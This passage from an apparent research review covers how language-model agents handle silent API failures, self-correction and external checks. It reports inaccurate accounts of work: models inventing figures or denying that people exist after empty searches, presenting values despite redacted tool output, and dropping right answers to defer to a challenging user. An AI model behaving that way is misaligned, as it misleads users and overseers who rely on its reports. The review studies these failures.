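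Another agent removed the department filter after two failed searches for engineers and received 42,619,384 records. It could have inferred from the two results that the filter was at fault, since a database of that size should contain some engineers. Instead, it tried `technology`. If it had reported 42 million as the number of engineers, the error would have changed from a silent empty result to a silent drop.

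### When the model weakens the request

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other services and got no silent empty results in 355 tool calls. One service lists voices by language. It does not publish the language codes it accepts, but the models all used codes from a well-known international standard, such as `en`.

The other service searches for cars. Its description of a car's condition reads "used or new", but the service also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 used cars without indicating that the user had asked for something else. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade: the model replaces the request with the nearest one that the documentation seems to allow. Listing every accepted value in the description removed the problem.

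The differential probe cannot detect a semantic downgrade, because `used` is a valid value and the service applies it correctly. Only a comparison with the user's original request would reveal the mistake. A downgrade is therefore more likely than an empty result to reach the user unnoticed.

The tests with models cover only these three companies, and each produced a different pattern. They show that the wording of a description can change the kind of mistake a model makes, but they are too few to show how common each kind is.

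### Is the interface or the model at fault?

Li and colleagues blame the interface. They argue that the model makes a reasonable guess, the service gives no sign that it did not recognize the request, and a better schema would solve the problem. The experiment supports this for the wrong requests, because models from every family made the same mistake and stopped making it when they had the list. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) makes a similar point about a search tool that returns only the first match but has the same description as one that returns every match. An agent that relies on the description cannot tell the two tools apart, so its errors are better evidence of a flaw in the tool than in the agent.

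The false answers are harder to blame on the interface. All the models got empty results, and most of their answers included some caveat, but one model said in 9 of 10 runs that the people it searched for didn't exist, without ever hedging, and another gave 8 of the roughly 11 invented figures. A model can know that American companies employ engineers without knowing the service's vocabulary. It could have said that the search found nothing and left open whether such people exist.

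*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with simulated tools that never returned a usable value. It counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with `[REDACTED]`. A clear error signal therefore helps a great deal. But the model could see the placeholder, and adding an instruction to state whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% without any change to the tools.

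When results were empty, the rate was 8.1%, well below the 41% rate of false claims in *SilentProbe*. The questions may explain part of the difference, because zero is a possible answer to "how many people work in engineering" but not to a question about a patient's latest blood test.

Models also have trouble deciding when a failed search justifies answering "no". In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is no if the phrase is missing from the complete index, but unknown if it is only missing from the top 20 search results. Models from three families often answered "no" in both cases, especially when the text only implied that the list was incomplete.

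Even an explicit failure message from a tool does not help every model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant articles from a search index and had the tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models then declined to answer 84% of the questions on average, up from 24% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory. This was not always a bad choice, since they were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions. But the questions were about facts in Wikipedia, not the contents of a company's private database.

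The explanation itself made a modest difference. In one set of questions, Haiku declined 25% after an empty list and 34% after an explained failure. In the other set, it declined 72% after an empty list and 80% after an explained failure.

Dip and colleagues tested agents on counting tasks in which the service silently returned a wrong number. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model from 2026, reported a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs. Nothing in the service's response showed the fault, so this figure is weak evidence against the model. But when the harness warned seven open models that a count had failed a check, they still reported it in 64.4% of the warned runs.

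## Whether models find their own errors without outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own output with no new information. When it reviews a calendar request this way, it may correct a wrong field name such as `time_zone`, leave it alone, or change another field that was right.

### What a review can gain and lose

Take a model that fills in 100 field names and gets 80 right. In a review, it changes 8 of the 80 right names to wrong ones. It also detects 6 of the 20 wrong names and repairs 3 of them. It now has 72 + 3 = 75 right names, five fewer than before. The general formula is:

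```
accuracy after review = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × d × r
```

In the example, the first accuracy a is 0.80, so 80 of 100 answers are right before the review. The review spoils a share h = 0.10 of the right answers, detects a share d = 0.30 of the errors, and repairs a share r = 0.50 of the errors it detects. It therefore repairs 3 answers, and would break even if it spoiled 3 of the 80 right ones, or h = 0.0375.

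The better the first answers are, the less damage a review can afford to do. This table keeps d and r the same:

| First accuracy | Errors repaired per 100 answers | Break-even share of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 15% |
| 80% | 3 | 3.75% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.79% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.15% |

A review that helps a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one, even if both are equally good at spotting errors. To judge whether a review is worthwhile, researchers need to count both the errors it caught and the right answers it made wrong.

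### Gains that depended on the answer key

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still improved without access to the right answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review. It could do this twice.

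In some of the earlier work, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. The review could never spoil a right answer, so h was zero. The model also got another try only when it was wrong, so even random switches between the options of a multiple-choice question could have raised the score. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the key:

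| Model and test | First answer | After review with the key | After two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
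| GPT-4, questions that combine facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones. Its score on the everyday knowledge test fell sharply, probably because the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

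The evidence of harm is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, which answered 200 questions from each of two tests. With the mildest of three review instructions, its score on each test was half a percentage point, or one question, lower after two reviews than at first. This is better evidence that review did not help than that it did harm.

Huang and colleagues also questioned two other kinds of reported gain. The first came from having several copies of a model debate their answers. On school mathematics, a debate that used nine responses from GPT-3.5 scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. The debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but the extra attempts could explain that improvement without any self-correction.

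In the other, the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt had. On a writing task with set requirements, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after it. A developer who plans to have a model check its output for every required field may do better to list those fields in the first prompt.

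### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that fails to correct an error when reviewing its work may not have noticed the error, or may have noticed it but been unable to fix it. To separate these possibilities, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 worked solutions from Google's PaLM 2 for their paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The tasks included sorting words and tracking which person holds which object. For most tasks, at least three people marked the first mistaken step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" when it combined its partial lists.

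Five models then tried to find the first mistake or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time when it judged each step separately. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 were below 25%. Judging every step in more detail led the models to report mistakes more often in solutions that had none, which raises h in the formula.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. The software deleted that step, had the model write a different one, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, between 18% and 44% of the wrong final answers became right. Between 0% and 11% of the right ones became wrong, although this range comes from few cases. In word sorting, for example, 5 of 45 right answers became wrong. Rewriting a randomly chosen step repaired only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so knowing the error's location helped.

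Even then, the benefit depended on the initial accuracy. On the object-tracking task, the method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. By the same calculation, it would break even at about 87%.

GPT-4 was looking for errors in PaLM 2's work, so its score does not measure self-correction. When PaLM 2 checked its own work, it located the error less than a quarter of the time. The repair method also differs from ordinary editing, because the model only had to write another step, without explaining what was wrong with the original.

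### Answers that change under challenge

A user can also prompt a review by expressing doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 conversations in which a model answered a question and a simulated user then challenged the answer, whether or not it was right. They tested ten models from 2023 or earlier on seven kinds of question. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

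The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal:

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| User claims a PhD and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| User says a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

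Only the first two challenges come close to intrinsic self-correction. The others state or imply that the answer is wrong, so a model may change it to defer to the user. The average drop of 17 points is therefore larger than the drop a neutral request to check would cause.

GPT-4 was among the steadier models, but its results show why accuracy can fall even when a model changes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. Because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it lost about 9 right answers for every 100 questions and could have gained at most about 3.5. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

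### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025) tried to tell these cases apart in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, he put it at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. In the other, he put it in the user's message, and the model began a new reply.

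In his simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. When the answer was in the model's own reply, the model stopped there without correcting it. When it was in the user's message, the model marked it wrong and gave 2. The model could evidently add 1 and 1, so an inability to do the sum can't explain why it left the error in its own reply.

Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

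```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn
                  ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)
```

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the planted error. The blind spot is 0 if a model is equally accurate whether the error is in the user's message or its own reply, and 1 if it corrects only errors in the user's message. Tsui also sets it to 0 if the model never corrects errors in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.7% on the easiest questions when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot on those questions is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

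The test has three parts. There are 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, and 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error. The other 448 are harder mathematics solutions containing errors that language models had actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The average accuracies were:

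| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The last row comes from adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

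Tsui attributes the blind spot to how few examples of self-correction the models had seen. In ordinary post-training datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. To test his explanation, he trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections. The blind spot on his tests fell by 76.0%, even though the tests are mostly mathematical and over 98% of the training examples came from sources outside mathematics.

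Part of that fall comes from how the formula works. On school mathematics, training raised the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply from 1.9% to 36.3%. But its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If the latter had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 44%, not the reported 35%.

Tsui also looked for a cause in the activations of two small models. He computed the average difference between their activations when the error was in their own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it probably works in some other way. *Spectral Origins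 of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of when such a word works, but its proof ends with the opposite of the intended inequality, so the theory does not settle the question.

### Why planted errors may mislead

A planted error is often one that the model would not have made. If a model reliably writes `timeZone`, it has a good chance of noticing `time_zone` when a researcher inserts it. If the model wrote `time_zone` itself, it probably rated that name as more likely, and it may do the same when it checks.

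Tsui's results for natural errors fit this concern. He collected errors that three small open models had made and not corrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics but only 9.9% of its own errors in a harder mathematics test. Leaving out that test's olympiad-level problems raised the figure only to 12.4%.

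These percentages are a lower bound on the share of errors a model knew enough to fix. The remaining errors could come from missing knowledge or another failure, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% reflects his controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

The two versions of the test also differ in where the model is in the conversation, not just in who appears to have made the error. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but after an error in its own reply it is partway through an answer that may look finished, and nobody has asked it to check anything. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model interrupts itself, which may be quite different from how well it reviews its work on request. A harness can partly avoid the problem by pasting the finished code into a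 new message and asking for a review.

### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models do stop to correct themselves. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. After an error in its own reply, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is based on. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average to 90.2%.

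Reasoning models use this ability much less on their own errors. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and the researchers called the text between consecutive answers a reflection. Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer or another right one, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

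These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because they are shares of all reflections, and most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the last, which was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If 80% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 2 points means that it corrected at least a tenth of its wrong answers. These gains are modest, but review without outside help did raise accuracy for these models, unlike the models in the 2023 experiments.

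The gain required a lot of extra text, with between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text in the solutions coming after the first answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning early, which shortened it by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

Kang and colleagues do not count corrections that a model makes before it reaches any final answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied checks of intermediate results, again in mathematics. They used GPT-5 to label the steps and report detailed figures for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Between 85% and 95% of its checks confirmed the earlier result. Up to 15% may therefore have found an error, and one correction in the middle of a long solution can decide whether the final answer is right. Skipping checks judged unnecessary from past experience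 shortened the reasoning by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

Models may also find their own errors more easily in mathematics than in API calls. A model can check a sum by doing it another way, or put a solution back into the equation. It can't use such methods to check whether Google called a field `summary` or `title`. Longer reasoning could help it recall a related name that makes one option more plausible, but can't supply a fact it never learned. These experiments did not test API names, so it is uncertain how far their results apply there.

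### When checking and retrying help

In the example with 100 field names, the reviewer wrongly rejected some right answers and replaced them with wrong ones. It might do better to discard each answer it rejects and try again from the beginning. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove when this works for a simplified task. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written steps that lead to an answer.)

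In their model, a solver writes one step at a time. A checker accepts or rejects the step, and the solver repeats rejected steps until the checker accepts one. Call the chance that a new step is right m, the share of right steps the checker rejects x, and the share of wrong steps it accepts y. The chance that an accepted step is right is then:

```
m × (1 − x) ÷ [m × (1 − x) + (1 − m) × y]
```

The chance that an accepted step is right is higher than the solver's accuracy, m, if the checker's two error rates, x and y, add up to less than 1, and lower if they add up to more than 1. The checker therefore only has to be better than a random guess. For example, if a solver is right 80% of the time and the checker rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 70% of wrong ones, the error rates add up to 0.8, and the chance that an accepted step is right is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.14), or about 84%.

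This checker is as inaccurate as the reviewer in the first example, which rejected 10% of the right names and 30% of the wrong ones, and lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%. The result differs here because each rejected answer is replaced with a new attempt, which is right 80% of the time.

The theorem assumes fixed error rates and unlimited, independent retries with the same chance of success. These assumptions fail when a model strongly favors a wrong answer. If it always writes `time_zone`, retrying produces the same mistake. If it sometimes writes the correct name, `timeZone`, its checks will tend to reject that name and accept `time_zone`. The two error rates may then add up to more than 1 for that field, and checking would make the mistake more common, even if the rates add up to less than 1 across all fields.

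### Training models to correct themselves

Training can change how often a model checks its work without making the checks more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to do multiplication and Sudoku. Reinforcement learning encouraged the models to reflect often and raised their scores on problems like those in training, but it did not reliably reduce their checking errors. These models are far too small to show what training does to a large one, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that checks its work often does so accurately.

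Kang and colleagues found something similar in larger models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning models' solutions, cut off after one to six possible answers, and kept the total amount of text the same. Training on solutions with six answers gave an accuracy about 4 points higher than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. The training made the models better at solving the problems but hardly any better at correcting their mistakes.

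Petrova and Vejsiu describe two other methods, which train correction directly through reinforcement learning. SCoRe trains a model over several turns, and S²R trains checking and correcting in two stages. They report that reinforcement learning produces useful self-correction, while training on examples does not. Training on Tsui's 5,306 examples did produce a large improvement, but he measured it on planted errors, which are probably easier for a model to correct than its own.

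After Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations that included challenges, it lost 60% less accuracy when challenged. Such training may teach a model to keep its right answers, which lowers h, without teaching it to find more errors.

### Newer models and their own code

Kang and colleagues' results contradict the general claim from 2023 that models can't improve their reasoning without outside help, although the improvement is small. Tyen and colleagues' narrower finding, that models have more trouble finding errors than fixing them, has held up better. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this finding also applies to code.

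Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what they do. Some of the programs contained code that behaves differently in the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, and no error appears. In 262 of 660 attempts at these programs, the converted code behaved differently from the original. The researchers then showed each model the original code and its own conversion, without saying who had written it, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions (31.7%).

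The models differed widely around this average. Six approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all 25 of its own. Three models account for 70 of the 83 mistakes. A score of zero does not by itself show good judgment, though, because a model that rejected every conversion would also score zero.

In one review, the model that approved everything correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently. It then wrongly concluded that the program's behaviour had not changed, because the code used the same division sign.

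Some of the approvals may be less serious than this. Reddy and colleagues counted a change from 2 to 2.0 as a fault because it can break code that expects an integer. With a looser comparison, the share of faulty conversions falls from 39.7% to about 26.7%. The study also tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and much older models such as Claude 3 Haiku, but not the strongest models of 2026.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on 212 tasks from real software projects. Each task involved a programmer's change that had passed review but contained a defect, which a later change fixed. For example, one programmer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a separate Python installation. The new method looked for a marker file that was missing from installations made with the popular tool conda, and the problem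 took 23 days to surface.

The agents received only the original task. Patel and colleagues then ran the project's tests for that task and the tests programmers had written for the later fix.

| Result | Average of 11 agents |
|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 60.7% |
| Completed it and avoided the later defect | 14.8% |
| Succeeded when told about the defect | 91.2% |

Claude Opus 5 did best, but it completed the task without the defect in only 24.5% of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed 92.0% of the original tasks, but it both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 20.8%. In 129 of the 212 tasks, the defect caused a wrong result rather than a crash, so an agent that only ran the program might have seen nothing unusual.

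This is a harder test than asking a model to review a finished answer, because nobody told the agents that anything might be wrong. Patel and colleagues also selected only tasks whose defects human programmers and reviewers had missed. The agents could use tools, so the test does not isolate intrinsic self-correction. But a lack of skill at repair does not easily explain the gap between 14.8% and 91.2%.

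Asking the agents to look ahead for problems raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed without the defect by 11.3 percentage points. But such instructions often reduced the share of original tasks that agents completed, and popular ready-made instructions for code review did not help them avoid the defects. Similarly, the bug hunt described earlier made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic about both good and bad patches.

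## Correction with outside evidence: compilers, tests and checks on results

Compilers, tests and server responses can supply information that a model's own review lacks. These checks differ in the mistakes they catch. For the calendar task and similar requests, each has a typical success and a typical blind spot:

| Check | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker or other static analysis | An invented method in Google's Java library | `time_zone` in a raw web request, which the checker treats as ordinary text |
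| Registry lookup | `gcal-quick-create`, if nobody has registered the name | The same name after an attacker has registered it |
| Schema validator | `time_zone`, if the schema forbids unknown fields | The time zone of Denver instead of Los Angeles |
| Unit test with a simulated server | A program that forgets to send the title | A wrong field name that the simulated server also uses |
| Trial call to the real service | "Pacific Time", which Google should reject | A field that the server silently ignores |
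| Invariant on the result | A count that does not add up | A wrong count that does add up |

### Checking names before the code runs

A Java compiler reports a call to a method that does not exist. Python has no equivalent compile-time check, so developers use separate static analysis tools such as Mypy and Pyright. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on Python programs written by six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B. It counted between 8.1% and 40% of the programs as using a library feature that did not exist, but this count includes programs that passed values of the wrong type to real functions, which is API misuse rather than hallucination.

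Static analysis detected between 14% and 85% of these hallucinations, depending on the tool, the model and the benchmark. The higher figures are flattering, because a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers inspected about 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand and estimated how many a better static tool could catch:

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
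|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The limit in the last column is the researchers' judgment, so it is less certain than its decimal places suggest. Some of the remaining errors depend on data that the checker cannot see. In one program, a model passed a list of pairs to `np.random.choice`, which needs a one-dimensional list. The function's published type information does not give the number of dimensions, so the checker had no rule to apply. In Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations came from vague task descriptions, which no code checker can fix.

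Reports from static tools also did little to help a model repair the errors they found. The researchers gave the faulty programs to OpenAI's o3-mini, with or without a tool's report, and asked for a correction. They give no single repair rate, but the results for GPT-4's programs on DS-1000 are typical of those for the stronger models. With Pyright's report, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. o3-mini did slightly better on both measures without a report from any static tool.

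Missing packages are the easiest case because the check only has to compare a name with a list. Mypy and a purpose-built grammar of library names did best on them. The grammar accepted only packages already installed in the test environment. Such a check would flag a malicious package even after an attacker had registered it, whereas a lookup in the public registry would not. It would also flag every genuine package that the project did not yet use, so someone would have to decide which ones to trust.

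### A checker for API migration

In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) built a checker for the common task of replacing an outdated API call with its successor. In Android, for example, `setAudioStreamType` takes a number, but its replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an object that the program must build first. One model used the correct new method but built the object with `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that does not exist. It also called `setStreamType` on a class that has no such method, although an older class does.

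The checker handles such code in three steps:

1. It builds a table of every class, constant and method in Android's official specification.
2. For each chain of calls, it works out the type of the first object.
3. It looks up each method in that type's entry, then moves on to the type that the method returns.

The checker does not have to compile the project, so it works on fragments. The researchers tested it on 51 migrations by each of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral. It found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's, with no false alarms. GPT-5-mini, judging the code without the specification, found 67% and 56%. A third of its reports on Qwen2.5's code and half of those on Codestral's were false alarms.

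The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since looking up a name in a table takes no guessing. However, the checker missed wrong argument types and functions that Android calls back later, and it does not look for legal calls that do the wrong thing. A migration can therefore be faulty even when the checker reports no problems. No invented name appeared in 6 of the 32 faulty migrations by Qwen2.5 or in 15 of the 36 by Codestral.

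Training a model to detect errors may also help. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a small model to mark the parts of an answer that the supplied code and documentation do not support. On code, it scored 0.60 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, while the best judge without such training scored 0.22. But another model had inserted the errors into correct answers, and the detector had trained on errors of the same kind, so it may do worse on natural ones.

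### Checking a request against the published parameters

Web APIs need a different check, because an ordinary type checker has no information about which fields a remote server accepts. Dip and colleagues tested such a check on nine public research APIs, including the US biotechnology centre NCBI's gene database and the wildlife database iNaturalist. Seven open models answered questions about the number of matching records, using documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. Each API ignores the wrong name without returning an error, so the model gets a count that is too high.

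| What the harness did | Wrong counts | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent every request | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Offered typed tool calls with a strict schema | 28.6% | 66.3% |
| Rejected parameters missing from the published list | 21.0% | 70.8% |

The rejection message lists the allowed parameters, so a model can often correct the request immediately. Most of the remaining errors involved APIs that put all their filters inside one long text parameter. In NCBI searches, for example, `human[orgn]` goes within the search text. The parameter check can reject a separate `organism` parameter, but the model must then find the right syntax without help from the documentation.

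Checking names against a list of valid ones also doesn't catch bad values. In another test, the altered documentation for iNaturalist gave a date format that the service ignores. The date parameter's name was correct, so the request passed the check, and all the answers were wrong. A schema that specified the date format could have caught this mistake.

### Error messages and repeated attempts

Running the program gives the model more information. In self-repair, a harness runs the code against tests, sends any error message back to the model and asks for a new version. Olausson and colleagues tested self-repair on models released in 2022 and 2023. According to *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), they found that it helped GPT-4 substantially, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

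Arimbur tested seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Allowing up to four repairs raised every model's score, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but this is partly an artefact, because the model's reasoning text sometimes prevented the test harness from extracting its first program correctly.

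These gains also include the benefit of simply trying again. For four of the models, Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts that received no error messages, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The results on HumanEval were:

| Model | First attempt | After up to four repairs | Any of five separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
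| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair did better than separate attempts for two models, equally well for one and worse for the smallest. The differences are at most six problems out of 164, and the separate attempts used a more random setting, so the comparison does not show how much the error message itself helped. Repair used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens.

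The models repaired some kinds of error much more often than others. On HumanEval, they repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives the wrong answer. A name error identifies the faulty word, while a failed assertion may show only that something is wrong. An API error that names the rejected field should therefore help more than a bare "bad request", although these problems did not involve web APIs.

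*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports similar gains on 32 problems chosen because models had often failed them. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily when they received runtime errors and details of failed tests, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. Choosing problems this way made some improvement on a new attempt likely even without feedback.

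In Arimbur's experiment, the same tests produced the error messages and decided whether the final program was right. As in the early self-correction experiments that used the answer key, a repair could never make a right answer wrong. A developer can legitimately use tests this way, but a program that passes may still contain errors the tests don't catch.

### When the test repeats the mistake

Tests of code that calls a web API often use a mock, a stand-in for the real service that returns a prepared response. It makes the test fast and avoids creating real calendars. But if the same model writes the program and the mock, both can contain the same wrong name:

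```
Program sends:    {"summary": "Example Calendar",
                   "time_zone": "America/Los_Angeles"}

Mock returns:     {"summary": "Example Calendar",
                   "time_zone": "America/Los_Angeles"}

Test requires:    response.time_zone = "America/Los_Angeles"
```

This test passes, although Google's field is `timeZone`, because every field name in the test came from the same memory as the mistake. The test makes matters worse by giving the model and the developer what looks like outside evidence that the code works.

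The example comes from reasoning, not an experiment, but agents do write many such tests. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Coding agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of other commits.

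Hora and Robbes identified mocks mainly by words such as "mock" and "stub" in the code, and a manual check found this correct in 94 of 100 cases. They did not measure how many mocks differed from the real service. The comparison shows that a passing test written by an agent is often worth checking, but it does not prove that agents prefer mocks, since people may give agents different work. A mock built from a recorded response would remove the problem in the example, because its field names would come from Google.

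### Trial calls and fifteen research databases

A trial call to the real service avoids the problem with mocks, but it can have real effects. Dip and colleagues ran simulated workflows with a harness that sent every request twice, and the harness repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. A developer can reduce this risk by using a test account or by sending only requests that read data.

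Even a harmless trial call may not reveal a mistake. Dip and colleagues sent read-only queries to 15 public research APIs, using the documented filter and then two or three plausible wrong names for it. Ten of the APIs reported success and returned the count for the unfiltered query. The size of the error varied enormously:

| API | Count with the wrong filter name | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
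| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 18,185 | 11,212 |

A researcher might notice that the ChEMBL count is 691 times too large, but would probably miss the error in the iNaturalist count, which is less than twice the correct number.

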